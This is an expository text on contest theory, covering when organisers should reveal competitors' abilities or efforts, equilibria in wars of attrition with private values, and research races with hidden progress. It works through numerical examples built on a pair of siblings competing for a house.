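An organiser often knows more about the competitors than they know about each other. A manager has seen every candidate's record, and a judge could order two litigants to disclose their finances. If the organiser reveals abilities, competitors who learn they are evenly matched try harder, and those who learn they are unequal usually ease off. Average total effort rises or falls depending on which effect is larger.

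### When the highest effort wins

Suppose each sibling's value for the house is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100 days of work. If the values stay hidden, a sibling with value v works v²/200 days. If the judge reveals them, the siblings randomise how long they work, and their total effort averages L/2 + L²/(2H) days, where L is the lower value and H the higher.

| Siblings' values | Total effort, values hidden | Total effort, values revealed |
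|---|---|---|
| 90 and 90 | 81 | 90 |
| 30 and 30 | 9 | 30 |
| 90 and 30 | 45 | 20 |
| Average over all pairs | 33.3 | 27.8 |

Revealing values raises effort most when both siblings have low values, because each had feared a stronger rival. But it cuts an unequal pair's effort by more than half, and unequal pairs are common enough that hiding values produces more effort on average.

A sibling with value v expects a payoff of v²/200 whether values are public or hidden, so neither sibling has reason to prefer either regime. When values are public, the stronger sibling gains the difference between the two values on average and the weaker gains nothing. Averaged over all possible rivals, this also gives v²/200.

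Total effort can differ even though payoffs are equal, because who gets the house can depend on whether values are hidden or public. When values are hidden, the sibling who wants the house more always gets it. When they are public, the siblings randomise their effort, so the one who wants it less sometimes wins. For example, a brother with a value of 30 beats a sister with a value of 90 one time in six. The house is therefore worth 66.7 days to its winner on average when values are hidden and 61.1 when they are public. Since payoffs are the same, total effort must be 5.6 days lower when values are public.

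Morath and Münster (2008), in *Private versus complete information in auctions*, showed that this holds generally when values are private and independent. Competitors' payoffs are the same whether values are hidden or revealed, but the all-pay contest produces less effort when everyone knows everyone's value. Hiding values also produces more effort in the earlier example of a sister who probably wants the house more than her brother does, with 59.4 days against 55.8, even though the sibling who values the house less sometimes wins when values are hidden.

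### When luck plays a part

The lottery contest has no such general answer. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each sibling is either strong, with a cost of 1 per day, or weak, with a cost of 2. If the two types are equally likely, total effort averages 35.4 days whether or not the judge reveals the costs. Malueg and Yates found the same equality in their version of the contest. The two averages differ when one type is more common, and the gap widens if the weak type's cost is higher.

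| Chance that a sibling is strong | Weak cost 2: hidden | Weak cost 2: revealed | Weak cost 4: hidden | Weak cost 4: revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28.9 | 28.7 | 17.2 | 16.4 |
| 50% | 35.4 | 35.4 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| 80% | 43.3 | 43.7 | 37.3 | 38.9 |

Wasser (2010), in *Rent-seeking Contests under Symmetric and Asymmetric Information*, reported that revealing abilities raises total effort if strong types are in the majority and lowers it if they are in the minority. Serena (2021), in *Harnessing beliefs to optimally disclose contestants' types*, explained this pattern, proved it for two competitors whose abilities are independent and either high or low, and extended it to contests less decisive than the lottery.

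A strong competitor works harder when a weaker rival does, because the rival is catching up, but a weak competitor works less when a stronger rival works harder, because the rival is pulling away. Suppose 80 per cent of siblings are strong and the weak type's cost is 4. If a weak brother and his strong sister know each other's abilities, he works 4 days and she works 16. If abilities are hidden, she thinks he is probably strong and works 22.4 days. He expects this, so he works only 3.7.

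If only 20 per cent are strong, a weak brother assumes his sister is probably weak too and works 5.9 days. A strong sister has to keep ahead of him, so she works 19.3 days instead of the 16 she would work if he knew how strong she was. Hiding abilities therefore discourages weak competitors when strong rivals are common, and makes strong competitors work harder when strong rivals are rare.

With a continuous range of abilities, Wasser had to rely on numerical solutions, which follow the same pattern. In a two-player lottery, hiding abilities produces more total effort if costs are spread symmetrically or lean towards the high end, but revealing them produces more if costs lean far enough towards the low end. The next table uses a prize of 100 and costs equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. The last column covers competitors who don't even know their own costs.

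| Number of competitors | Total effort, revealed | Total effort, hidden | Total effort, own cost unknown too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.3 | 52.4 | 50.0 |
| 3 | 68.9 | 71.5 | 66.7 |
| 5 | 85.3 | 89.3 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 106.8 | 110.0 | 90.0 |

More luck can reverse whether hiding or revealing abilities produces more total effort. If each competitor starts with free lottery tickets worth 10 days of work, hiding abilities still produces more effort with three competitors, but revealing them produces more with ten, at 31.1 days compared with 29.1.

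Information about a rival affects a player's effort only if the rival's effort changes what the player's own effort achieves. In the neutral contest of Sorokin and Matros (a = 0), the rival's effort has no such influence, so revealing costs does not change effort. Under suppression (a = 1), a wide gap between the players weakens the effect of effort. In that case, if costs are equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, revealing them raises average effort per player slightly, from 0.279 to 0.282.

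### When competitors don't know their own ability

In every row of Wasser's table, total effort is lowest in the last column, where competitors don't know their own costs. He proved that this holds in all lottery contests whose competitors have the same average cost. Someone who doesn't know her cost chooses her effort as if it were average. But a cost below the average raises effort by more than a cost equally far above it lowers effort, so competitors who know their costs exert more effort on average.

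Competitors who know their own costs don't necessarily spend more money, even when they put in more effort. In the siblings' contest, where each sibling's cost per day of work is equally likely to be 1 or 4, total effort averages 25.6 days if each knows at least her own cost and 20 days if neither does. Yet their total spending on a prize worth 100 averages only 41 in the first case and 50 in the second, because a high-cost sibling who doesn't know her cost works more days than she would if she knew it.

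The result also depends on what the competitors don't know. A high cost is equivalent to a low value only if the sibling knows their own cost or value. Suppose a day costs 1 and neither sibling knows whether the house is worth 100 or 25 to them. Both act as if it were worth the average, 62.5, and total effort is 31.3 days, more than in either of the other regimes. If the highest effort wins and values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, siblings who don't know their own values work 50 days in total, against 33.3 if each knows only their own. Wasser attributes this ranking for two-player all-pay contests to a second paper by Morath and Münster.

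### When only one competitor has a secret

Sometimes one side knows something and the other doesn't. Suppose the house is worth the same to both siblings, either 100 or 25 with equal probability, and only the brother has had it valued. Karl Wärneryd studied lottery-type contests of this kind in 2003. The brother's best response to his sister's effort x is √(V·x) − x, where V is the true value. Putting this into her condition for the best effort gives

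x = (average of √V)²/4

The sister, who does not know what the house is worth, works 14.1 days. Her brother, who does know, works 23.4 days if the house is valuable and 4.7 if it is not, so total effort averages 28.1 days. If he had to show her the valuation, it would average 31.3. Without the valuation, she wins 56 per cent of the time, but mostly when the house is worth little.

The answer is different if the secret is the prize's value to the brother alone. Zhang and Zhou (2014), in *Information Disclosure in Contests*, solved the lottery contest in which everyone knows the sister's value v and only the brother knows his own. If his value is either L or H, and he makes some effort in both cases, the organiser should reveal his value if v is at least √(L·H) and hide it otherwise. The probabilities of L and H don't affect this rule. In the next table his value is equally likely to be 25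 or 100, so the threshold is 50.

| Sister's value | Total effort, brother's value hidden | Total effort, brother's value revealed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 19.3 | 18.4 |
| 50 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 100 | 32.1 | 35.0 |

A sister with a value of 30 is an underdog against a brother with 100. If she finds this out, she cuts her effort from 6.6 days to 5.3, and he cuts his from 19.1 to 17.8. A sister with a value of 100 instead raises her effort from 18.4 days to 25 when she learns that her brother is her equal.

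### Revealing some abilities and hiding others

An organiser can reveal some information and withhold the rest. Suppose the sister's value is 30 and the brother's is equally likely to be 4, 25 or 100. Total effort averages 11.3 days if the judge hides the brother's value and 13.4 days if the judge reveals it.

The judge can raise total effort to 14.0 by announcing either that the brother's value is 4 or that it is "25 or 100". The threshold rule, applied to two values at a time, explains why. The sister's value of 30 is below √(25 × 100) = 50, so pooling 25 and 100 increases total effort. It is above √(4 × 100) = 20 and √(4 × 25) = 10, so separating 4 from both also increases it. Zhang and Zhou proved that an organiser never needs to pool more than two values.

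The best announcement policy may have to be random. In one of Zhang and Zhou's examples, rescaled here, the sister's value is 25 and the brother's is 10, 40 or 90. Hiding the brother's value gives 14.3 days of total effort, and revealing it gives 14.0. The best policy gives 14.5 and uses two messages, "10 or 90" and "40 or 90". If the brother's value is 90, the organiser sends the first message about two times in three and the second otherwise. This works only if the sister believes that the organiser will follow the policy, so Zhang and Zhou assume that the organiser commits to it before learning anything about the brother.

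Serena asked the same question when both abilities are hidden. He found that the organiser should reveal abilities if both competitors are strong and say nothing otherwise, however common strong competitors are. When each competitor is equally likely to have a cost of 1 or 4, this raises average total effort from 25.6 days to 26.7.

Under this policy, a strong sister who hears nothing can infer that her brother is weak. A weak brother learns nothing from silence, because he would hear nothing whether his sister was strong or weak. He therefore works 5.3 days against a strong sister, instead of the 4 he would work if he knew she was strong, and she works 17.8 instead of 16. The drawback is that two weak siblings also work 5.3 days each, instead of the 6.25 they would work if each knew the other was weak.

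An organiser who sees that both siblings are weak would like to tell them so. But if the siblings expected this, a weak brother who heard nothing would know that his sister was strong, and the organiser would lose the benefit of staying silent. Serena shows that the organiser does better by committing to its disclosure policy in advance.

### What competitors reveal themselves

The organiser may not control what competitors learn. *Voluntary Disclosure in Asymmetric Contests* (Ewerhart and Lareida, 2024) studies contests with an element of luck in which competitors can choose to prove their own ability. If the contest is "uniformly asymmetric", meaning roughly that the same side is the favourite whatever each side's ability, then every competitor's ability becomes known in the only equilibrium.

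A simpler case, in which only the brother's value is secret, shows how this can happen. The sister's value is known to be 100, and the brother's is equally likely to be 36 or 64. If he would keep quiet at either value, she works 21.2 days, and a brother with a value of 36 expects a payoff of 2.0. If he proves that his value is 36, she works only 19.5 days and his payoff rises to 2.5, so he reveals it. Silence then shows that the brother's value is 64, which lowers his payoff from 11.6 to 9.7. An organiser who wanted to hide abilities in such a contest would have to stop the weaker side from proving its weakness.

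When competitors can't prove their ability directly, their past performance may reveal it. According to *Two-Stage Contests with Private Information*, weak competitors in a contest won by the highest effort want to appear strong, and strong ones want to appear weak. If the same people will compete again, this leads some competitors of different ability to exert the same effort in the first contest, so its result only partly reveals who is strong.

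### Shortlists and attendance

Competitors can also learn about their rivals' abilities from being admitted to a contest. In *Restricting Entries to All-Pay Contests*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022) use the start-up incubator Y Combinator, which interviews roughly the top 7 per cent of its applicants, as an example of an organiser who screens competitors before they compete. An applicant who gets an interview learns that the other interviewees are strong too. This may make her try harder, but having fewer rivals could make her try less.

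Suppose three people want the house, their values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, and the judge lets only the two with the highest values compete. Before admission, someone with a value of 50 thinks a given rival is equally likely to be stronger or weaker. Both rivals are therefore weaker with probability 1/4, exactly one is with probability 1/2, and neither is with probability 1/4. Admission rules out the last case, so once admitted she should think her remaining rival is stronger with probability 1/2 divided by 3/4, or 2/3.

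Working out the equilibrium from these beliefs, as in the contest without a shortlist, gives the following efforts:

| Value of the house | All three compete | Only the top two compete |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| 90 | 48.6 | 59.1 |
| 100 | 66.7 | 77.3 |
| Average total effort | 50 | 62.1 |

The shortlist raises everyone's effort. Sun and colleagues claim instead that every competitor works hardest if the organiser admits everyone. They reach this result because their formula for beliefs puts the chance of a stronger rival in this example at 80 per cent instead of two-thirds. The formula also understates the chance of meeting a rival just below one's own level, so a bit more effort appears to gain little.

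*Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) finds that smaller shortlists raise individual effort, as they do here. It also concludes that an organiser of a large contest who wants the most total effort should admit at most about 32 per cent of applicants. But its results for large contests can't be right, because they imply that total effort grows in proportion to the number of applicants while the prize money stays the same. Competitors would stay out if they expected the effort to outweigh their winnings. With ten applicants and two places, the method that produced the table would have someone who values the house at 100 work 166 days for it. The case for a shortlist is therefore sound in small examples like this one, but unsettled for contests with hundreds of applicants.

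Competitors may also be unsure who will turn up. Fu, Lu and Zhang (2016), in *Disclosure policy in Tullock contests with asymmetric stochastic entry*, found that the organiser should either announce attendance or keep it secret, whichever makes the contest more balanced. Suppose the sister values the house at 100 and the brother values it at 25 in a lottery contest. If she turns up 90 per cent of the time and he turns up 45 per cent of the time, secrecy gives 11.3 days of effort on average and announcing attendance gives 8.1. Under secrecy she holds back because he may not be there, and this encourages him to try harder. If the probabilities are swapped, secrecy gives only 5.0 days and announcing still gives 8.1. If both are equally likely to turn up, the two policies give the same effort.

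### Revealing effort instead of ability

An organiser can reveal competitors' past effort as well as their abilities, for example by publishing lobbying expenses or a research leaderboard. In Hinnosaar's model of sequential contests, each player acts once, and the organiser decides when to disclose the effort made so far. Each additional disclosure raises total effort.

Suppose three identical players, each with a cost of 1 per unit of effort, compete for a prize of 100 in a lottery contest. If all three act at once, total effort is 66.7. If one goes first and the other two see her effort before acting simultaneously, total effort is higher. Let X be total effort, with effort and payoffs measured as shares of the prize. Given the followers' best responses, a total of X requires the first player to exert 2X² − X. Her payoff is then (2X − 1)(1 − X), which is highest at X = 3/4. Total effort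 therefore rises to 75, of which she contributes half. Hinnosaar (2019) calculates in *Contest Architecture with Public Disclosures* that it rises to 78.9 if the third player also sees the second player's effort.

A player whose effort is visible has an extra reason to work, because her effort discourages those who come later. They cut back by less than she adds, so total effort rises. If they cut back by more, she could increase her payoff by working harder, since the total would fall, and so she would not yet be at her best effort. Five players who move one after another exert more total effort than 24 who move at the same time. An organiser who wants more research should therefore publish progress reports, while one who wants less lobbying should keep each player's spending secret until everyone has spent.

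Two identical players are an exception, and their total effort stays at 50. The first player already works 25 days, the point at which her rival's best response peaks, so a small change in her effort would not make him work any less.

The result also requires players of equal, known ability. Suppose the sister values the house at 100 and the brother at 75. If they act at the same time, they work 42.9 days in total. If he sees her effort first, the total rises to 50, because she works hard enough to discourage him. If she sees his effort first, the total falls to 37.5, because he holds back to avoid provoking her. Revealing the weaker player's effort can therefore reduce total effort.

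### Experiments

In lottery contests, experiments that compare disclosure policies have to detect small differences. In every example above with two siblings whose costs are both private, revealing those costs changes total effort by less than 5 per cent. People in laboratory lotteries overspend by much more than that, whether values are public or private, which can easily mask the effect of disclosure. The organiser of a real lottery-type contest would change total effort far more by curbing such overspending than by perfecting the disclosure policy. In contests where the highest effort wins, the theoretical gain from hiding abilities is larger, a fifth in the siblings' example, so an experiment would have a better chance of detecting it.

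## Wars of attrition against a rival of unknown strength

A long struggle, like an organiser, can reveal a competitor's ability. If the judge refuses to rule, the siblings are in a war of attrition, in which both keep paying their lawyers until one drops the claim and leaves the house to the other. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the model in 1974 for animals that compete for food or territory, and economists have since applied it to strikes, price wars and governments that put off painful budget reforms.

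As in an all-pay contest, the sibling prepared to hold out longer is sure to win. But here the winner stops spending when the loser quits, so both spend the same amount.

### When the siblings know each other's values

Suppose the house is worth 100 days of legal fees to each sibling. If the brother knew that his sister would quit on day 30, he would wait until then, so she would do better to quit at once. In the equilibrium in which they behave alike, both therefore quit at random times. Staying one more day costs each sibling a day's fees and wins the house if the other quits that day. Each is indifferent between staying and quitting if the other's hazard rate, the chance of quitting on a given day after not having quit before, is 1 per cent.

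Since either player might quit, the war lasts 50 days on average, so together they spend an average of 100 days, the full value of the house. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) point out in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition* that, on average, a player gains nothing by competing rather than staying away.

If the house is worth 100 to the sister and 50 to her brother, he must quit at a rate of 1 per cent a day to keep her indifferent between staying and quitting, and she must quit at 2 per cent a day to keep him indifferent. Oddly, the sister is therefore the first to give up two-thirds of the time, even though she wants the house more. In other equilibria, one sibling quits immediately because the other would never quit.

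### When each sibling knows only their own value

Now let each player's value come from a distribution F with density f. We look for a plan t(v) that both players follow, in which a player with a higher value holds out longer.

Suppose a player with value v holds out until t(z), the time at which a rival with value z would quit. If she raises z slightly, she outlasts a few more rivals, with probability f(z) per unit of z, and gains v each time. But she also has to wait longer, at the rate t′(z), against all rivals with higher values, who make up a share 1 − F(z). Her payoff therefore changes at the rate

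v·f(z) − t′(z)·(1 − F(z))

In equilibrium this rate is zero at z = v, so t′(v) = v·f(v)/(1 − F(v)). A player with a value of zero quits at once, and integrating from there gives

t(v) = ∫₀ᵛ x·f(x)/(1 − F(x)) dx

With this plan, her payoff changes with z at the rate (v − z)·f(z), which is positive when z is below v and negative when z is above v, so no other quitting time is better.

If values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the integral is t(v) = −v − ln(1 − v). The table converts this to the siblings' scale of 0 to 100 days.

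| Value of the house | Quits after (days) | Average spending (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.3 | 2 |
| 40 | 11.1 | 8 |
| 60 | 31.6 | 18 |
| 80 | 80.9 | 32 |
| 90 | 140.3 | 40.5 |
| 99 | 361.5 | 49 |

A sibling with value v spends v²/200 days on average, the same as in the all-pay contest, because revenue equivalence holds here too. Together the siblings again spend 33.3 days on average, a third of the highest possible value. Half of all wars end within 5.4 days, but a few very long ones raise the average length to 16.7 days.

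The war of attrition is riskier than the all-pay contest, though. A sister with a value of 80 who meets a brother with a value of 90 loses 80.9 days of fees, compared with 32 in the all-pay contest. The result that average spending is equal also assumes that the siblings' values are independent. According to Hörisch and Kirchkamp, *An Analysis of the War of Attrition and the All-Pay Auction* (Krishna and Morgan, 1997) shows that when values are related, the war of attrition produces at least as much spending as the all-pay contest.

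### What a rival's persistence reveals

A sibling with a value above about 80 is willing to spend more than the house is worth. This is rational because she cannot recover the fees she has already paid, so each day she only has to compare the cost of another day with the chance that her brother will quit.

That chance falls as the war goes on. After 31.6 days, every brother with a value below 60 has quit, so one who remains must have a value between 60 and 100. In general, if y is the lowest value that a remaining rival can have, the formula for t′ implies that his hazard rate is 1/y. A player whose value is y gains y with probability 1/y per day, which just covers the daily cost of 1, so she quits. A player with a higher value still expects to gain more than the daily cost, so she stays. Both siblings grow more pessimistic over time, but the one with the higher value finds staying worthwhile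 for longer.

A sister with a value of 80 faces these odds:

| Days so far | Brother's lowest possible value | Chance per day that he quits | Her chance of winning | Her expected gain from then on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 20 | 5% | 75% | 22.5 |
| 11.1 | 40 | 2.5% | 67% | 13.3 |
| 31.6 | 60 | 1.7% | 50% | 5 |
| 50.4 | 70 | 1.4% | 33% | 1.7 |
| 80.9 | 80 | 1.25% | 0% | 0 |

### Why one war can have many equilibria

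The all-pay contest with private values has only one equilibrium for two players, but the war of attrition has infinitely many. Nalebuff and Riley proved that even when both players' values come from the same distribution, one player may hold out much longer than the other would with the same value, whatever that value is.

If the siblings' values are spread evenly, quitting times are in equilibrium whenever the odds v/(1 − v) of the brother's value are a fixed multiple of the odds of the sister's value that quits at the same moment. A multiple of 1 gives the plan above. A multiple of 4 gives the last two columns here, calculated from a formula in Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026), in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*:

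| Value of the house | Both behave alike | Aggressive sister | Passive brother |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.3 | 6.6 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 19.3 | 38.8 | 6.6 |
| 80 | 80.9 | 120.2 | 38.8 |

These expectations are self-fulfilling. A brother who expects his sister to hold out quits early, which makes holding out worthwhile for her. She gets the house 72 per cent of the time, although neither sibling tends to value it more.

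Any visible difference can decide which player is aggressive, even if it is unrelated to strength. Nalebuff and Riley suggest that this may explain pecking orders among animals, in which lower-ranked animals occasionally mount a serious challenge. They also imagine two colours of bird that each defend a different part of the trees aggressively, and both are better off because they spend less on fighting. In the siblings' example, total spending falls from 33.3 days to 27.6, and a player who was aggressive in half of such contests and passive in the other half would gain 18.1 days on average, compared with 16.7 if everyone behaved alike.

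The equilibria take a different form if every possible value is well above zero. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero show that the equilibria in this case differ from one another in how many of one player's types quit at the very start.

### Rivals who never quit

A small chance that the rival will never quit can eliminate all but one of these equilibria. Nalebuff and Riley gave the example of an animal so enraged that it fights to the death. In 1986 the economists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole gave the example of a firm whose costs are so low that it makes a profit even while sharing the market. Another example would be a state that stays in a technology race whatever the danger.

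Suppose each sibling has a 1 per cent chance of being stubborn in this way. Once every ordinary brother has quit, an ordinary sister has no reason to wait, since she can only be facing a stubborn one. The last ordinary brother and the last ordinary sister must therefore quit at the same time. This determines the multiple that was free before, which must be 1 if both siblings' values come from the same distribution. Otherwise their behaviour barely changes. A sibling with a value of 80 quits after 78.6 days instead of 80.9, though one with a value of 100 quits after 365 days instead of holding out indefinitely.

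Amann and Leininger instead obtained a unique equilibrium by penalising the winner for a small part of the extra time she was prepared to hold out. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero show that this is mathematically equivalent to adding a small chance of stubbornness. Penalising the winner for 1 per cent of the gap between her planned time and the loser's matches the same types of sister and brother as a 1 per cent chance of stubbornness.

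Allowing for a few stubborn siblings who never quit also resolves the odd result for siblings with known values of 100 and 50. If sisters quit at 2 per cent a day, only the stubborn 1 per cent remain after 230 days. Brothers, who quit at 1 per cent a day, would take 460 days to reach that point. For both groups to reach it on the same day, nine in ten brothers, who want the house less, have to quit at the start. The economists Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul used stubborn types in a similar way in 2000 to study bargaining.

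### Perceived strength

Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, found that when players' values are private, a player who seems weaker gives way even when he is in fact the stronger. In Myatt's terms, a player is perceived to be stronger if others believe that her value comes from a more favourable distribution, whatever her value actually is.

Suppose everyone knows that the sister's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 200, and the brother's anywhere between 0 and 100. Each again has a 1 per cent chance of being stubborn.

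| Brother's value | Quits after, if her value is also at most 100 | Quits after, if hers may be up to 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19.0 days | 0.4 days |
| 80 | 78.6 days | 9.5 days |

The reason is the same as with known values. Late in the war, the remaining sisters have values near 200, so brothers need to quit at only about half a per cent a day to keep them indifferent between staying and quitting, while sisters quit at about 1 per cent a day. Most brothers must therefore leave early if both sides are to run out at the same time. A brother values the house more than his sister does a quarter of the time, but if neither is stubborn he wins it only about one time in nine. The sister benefits from her reputation without holding out much longer. With a value of 50, she is prepared to stay for 22 days instead of 19.

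As the chance of stubbornness shrinks towards zero, the perceived weaker player almost always quits at once. When that chance is one in a million, even a brother with a value of 90 quits within a hundredth of a day. Myatt obtained the same result by imposing a very distant deadline or by charging the winner for part of her planned time. If real contests behaved like this limit, actual strength would not matter, the house would often go to the wrong sibling, and a reputation for wanting something would help people more than actually wanting it. The war of attrition also could not explain long strikes or long delays in budget reform, which are among its main uses.

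However, the chance of stubbornness may have to be extremely small before the limiting result is a good approximation. If the sister's value lies between 0 and 110, instead of between 0 and 200, a 1 per cent chance of stubbornness gives her only a small advantage: with a value of 50, she holds out as long as a brother with a value of 56. Even if the chance is one in a million, she only matches a brother with a value of 75. Myatt acknowledges that the weaker player exits rapidly rather than instantly when the chance is not negligible, and that players who seem nearly equal do fight.

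Myatt (2025), in *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition*, adds that greater uncertainty about a player tends to make her stronger, because her strength depends on the highest values she might place on the prize. A player whose value lies between 0 and 200 has an advantage over one whose value lies between 90 and 110, although both average 100. A competitor who wants rivals to give up therefore has some reason to keep them uncertain about her value, even if this doesn't raise their average estimate of it.

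### Three or more siblings

Adding a third sibling mainly changes the start of the war. Suppose all three are still competing and one is the next to quit. If she waits another day and one rival leaves, she will be the weakest type still possible in a two-person war, and that type expects to gain nothing. Waiting helps her only if both rivals quit at practically the same moment, so she should leave now. In 1999 the economists Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer showed that the players with the lowest values therefore quit immediately, leaving one more competitor than there are prizes.

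If the three siblings' values are 30, 60 and 90, the one with 30 quits at once. Each of the other two then knows that their rival's value is above 30, and the one with 60 holds out for 26 days. Averaged over all possible values, the siblings spend 50 days in total, as in the all-pay contest with three players.

The result is different if quitters must keep paying until the whole contest ends, as firms might when their industry cannot settle on a technical standard. Bulow and Klemperer found that each player's quitting time then does not depend on the number of rivals. Players also don't have to leave immediately if one concession ends the war for everyone, as when several people wait for one of them to volunteer. *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values* (2023) concludes that identical players all stay in at the start, and that instant exit comes from differences between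 players.

### What people do in the laboratory

People usually put too much effort into laboratory contests, but not into wars of attrition. In *Less fighting than expected*, Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008) had 282 subjects compete in pairs for a prize of 100 over as many as 24 rounds. Each subject had a private cost per second, in most sessions between 2.2 and 4.4. In the equilibrium where both players use the same strategy, a subject with a cost of 3.3 should hold out for about 18 seconds.

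Some subjects watched a clock and their rising costs, and chose when to stop. Others stated in advance how long they would hold out, and a third group played an all-pay contest.

| Format | Planned time, compared with equilibrium | Total spending, compared with equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| War of attrition with a running clock | 18% lower | 21% lower |
| War of attrition with times set in advance | 8% lower (not significant) | 11% lower |
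| All-pay contest | 13% higher (not significant) | 4% lower (not significant) |

Collusion does not seem to explain the early quitting, since subjects who met a new rival every round behaved like those who faced the same one six times in a row. Behaviour also did not change with experience. Risk aversion fits better, because in theory it lowers spending more in the war of attrition than in the all-pay contest. But the two versions of the war of attrition carry the same risks, so risk aversion cannot explain why a running clock made people quit sooner, and Hörisch and Kirchkamp have no explanation for this. They also found no sign of overworkers in wars of attrition, although Müller and Schotter had seen them in all-pay contests.

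Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010), in *War of Attrition*, found behaviour much closer to equilibrium. Pairs of subjects acted as firms that each earned 100 a second while they shared a market and 400 a second once the rival had left. Each firm had a private cost per second, and the round had a 1 per cent chance of ending every second. In some sessions costs ranged from 95 to 405, so about 2 per cent of firms could profit from sharing and had no reason to leave. In others they ranged from 40 to 460, and about 14 per cent had no reason to leave.

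In the last ten rounds, the higher-cost firm left first in 76 per cent of pairs and the lower-cost firm in 18 per cent. The other 6 per cent ended before either left. When the gap in costs was large, the higher-cost firm almost always left first. The median difference between actual and equilibrium exit times was zero, and wars were shorter where more firms had no reason to leave, as the theory predicts. Subjects behaved the same whether the experimenters described staying as a loss or as a missed gain. Oprea and colleagues count 3,800 wars, but 190 subjects playing 20 rounds in pairs make 1,900, so they appear to have counted each war once for each player.

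In both experiments the war ends when the loser quits, so nobody sees how long the winner would have stayed. The market experiment had a single equilibrium because it included firms that never had to leave, whereas Hörisch and Kirchkamp's subjects could in principle have settled on any of many equilibria. Asymmetric equilibria can reduce spending, but they are unlikely to explain the shortfall, because anonymous players who change partners every round have little to coordinate on.

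Outside the laboratory, competitors can often end a war of attrition by attacking. In *Fight or Flight*, van Leeuwen, Offerman and van de Ven let players who knew only their own strength fight, flee or wait, and gave a bonus to a player whose rival fled without a battle. In theory, when the bonus is intermediate, weaker players flee before others start to fight, so waiting reduces the number of battles. The experiment supported the main predictions, but some subjects attacked when they would have earned more by not attacking.

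## Research races in which a rival's progress cannot be seen

In a war of attrition, a competitor mainly has to guess how long its rival will hold out, but in a research race the rival can also win outright at any moment. A firm that hears nothing from its rival has to judge whether the rival is stuck, has given up or is about to finish.

### When past progress does not matter

Suppose two firms race to develop a vaccine that is worth 100 to the first to succeed and nothing to the other. Each pays 20 a year for research and has a hazard rate of 1 per year, which means that success takes a year on average. In the simplest models this rate never changes, so a firm that has failed for three years is no closer to success than on its first day.

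Each firm then expects to gain 100 − 20 = 80 a year during the race, so it should keep working until someone wins. Having a rival halves a firm's expected payoff, from 80 to 40, but doesn't change what it should do. Spying would not help, because nothing in the rival's laboratory predicts when the rival will succeed.

In most early models of patent races, firms could not see their rivals' progress. In 1983 Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues pointed out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that these models did not describe races, because no firm could ever pull ahead.

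### Small leads and late news

Now suppose a firm must prepare for a year before it has any chance of success, after which its hazard rate is 1 as before, and research costs 40 a year. A firm researching alone gains 20 on average. If two firms start together and neither ever quits, each loses 10 on average.

If one firm starts a month earlier and each can see what the other is doing, the later firm should stay out, even though it would have a 46 per cent chance of winning if both stayed in. After three months, the leader has so little preparation left to pay for that it would carry on even if the later firm never quit. The later firm has done only two months' work by then and would lose about 6 more by staying to the end, so it would quit. Since it can foresee this, it does better not to start.

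Fudenberg and colleagues showed that even a tiny lead can shut a rival out of a research race if the rival can never overtake. They described two ways a rival might overtake. If research has stages, the firm that is behind may get lucky and complete the first stage before the leader does. Or, if firms see each other's effort only after a delay, a firm slightly behind can speed up and pass the leader before the leader responds. In either case, firms that are nearly level compete hard, and a firm drops out only when it falls far behind. As the delay shrinks to zero, a tiny lead again becomes decisive.

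### What silence reveals about a rival's progress

Suppose the vaccine requires two breakthroughs, one after the other, and each arrives at a rate of 1 per year. A firm sees nothing of its rival's work until the rival announces a finished vaccine. By time t, the rival has made no breakthrough with probability e^(−t) and exactly one with probability t·e^(−t). If it has announced nothing, one of these must be true, so the probability that it has made the first breakthrough is

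t·e^(−t) / (e^(−t) + t·e^(−t)) = t/(1 + t)

Suppose a firm's rival needs two breakthroughs to win, each arriving at a rate of 1 per year. If the rival has not finished after t years, the probability that it has made the first breakthrough is t/(1 + t), which is one half after one year, three quarters after three years and nine tenths after nine. A rival with one breakthrough finishes at a rate of 1 per year, and a rival with none cannot finish yet, so t/(1 + t) is also the rival's hazard rate as the firm sees it. The longer the rival goes without finishing, the more likely the firm should think it is to win soon.

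Fear of a rival's progress can change how a firm does its research. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) studies firms that can either develop a product with an old technology or first search for a faster one, as vaccine makers did when they chose between viral vectors and mRNA. Suppose the search takes a year on average, development with the new technology takes another year, and development with the old technology takes two and a half. The new route is faster on average, but a firm can't win with it until the search succeeds, whereas the old technology might succeed any day. With these numbers, the old technology is the better choice if the rival's hazard rate (its rate of success, given that it hasn't yet succeeded) stays above 0.5 per year.

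If the firms can see each other's breakthroughs, both search until one finds the new technology, and the other then falls back on the old one. Kim and Poggi found that if they can't, they either keep searching or, after some time, move part of their effort to the old technology. With the numbers above, there is an equilibrium in which both search for four months and then move five-sixths of their effort to the old technology. By then, each firm believes there is only a one-in-four chance that its rival has found the new technology. Half of the rival's hazard rate of 0.5 comes from this possibility and half from its work on the old technology. The race takes 1.24 years on average, compared with 1.21 if breakthroughs are visible, so secrecy changes how the firms work much more than how soon one of them succeeds.

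### When to stop improving a product

A firm that already has a product to sell must decide whether to launch it or keep improving it. Suppose the product is worth x today, an improvement that would make it worth 100 arrives at a rate of 1 per year, and a rival that launches first takes the whole market. The rival again needs two breakthroughs and launches as soon as it has both. While the firm waits, it has a chance to gain 100 − x at rate 1, but it risks losing x at the rival's hazard rate, which is h = t/(1 + t) after t years. It should launch if x is at least 100/(1 + h). This threshold is 100 at the start, about 67 after one year, and about 57 after three years.

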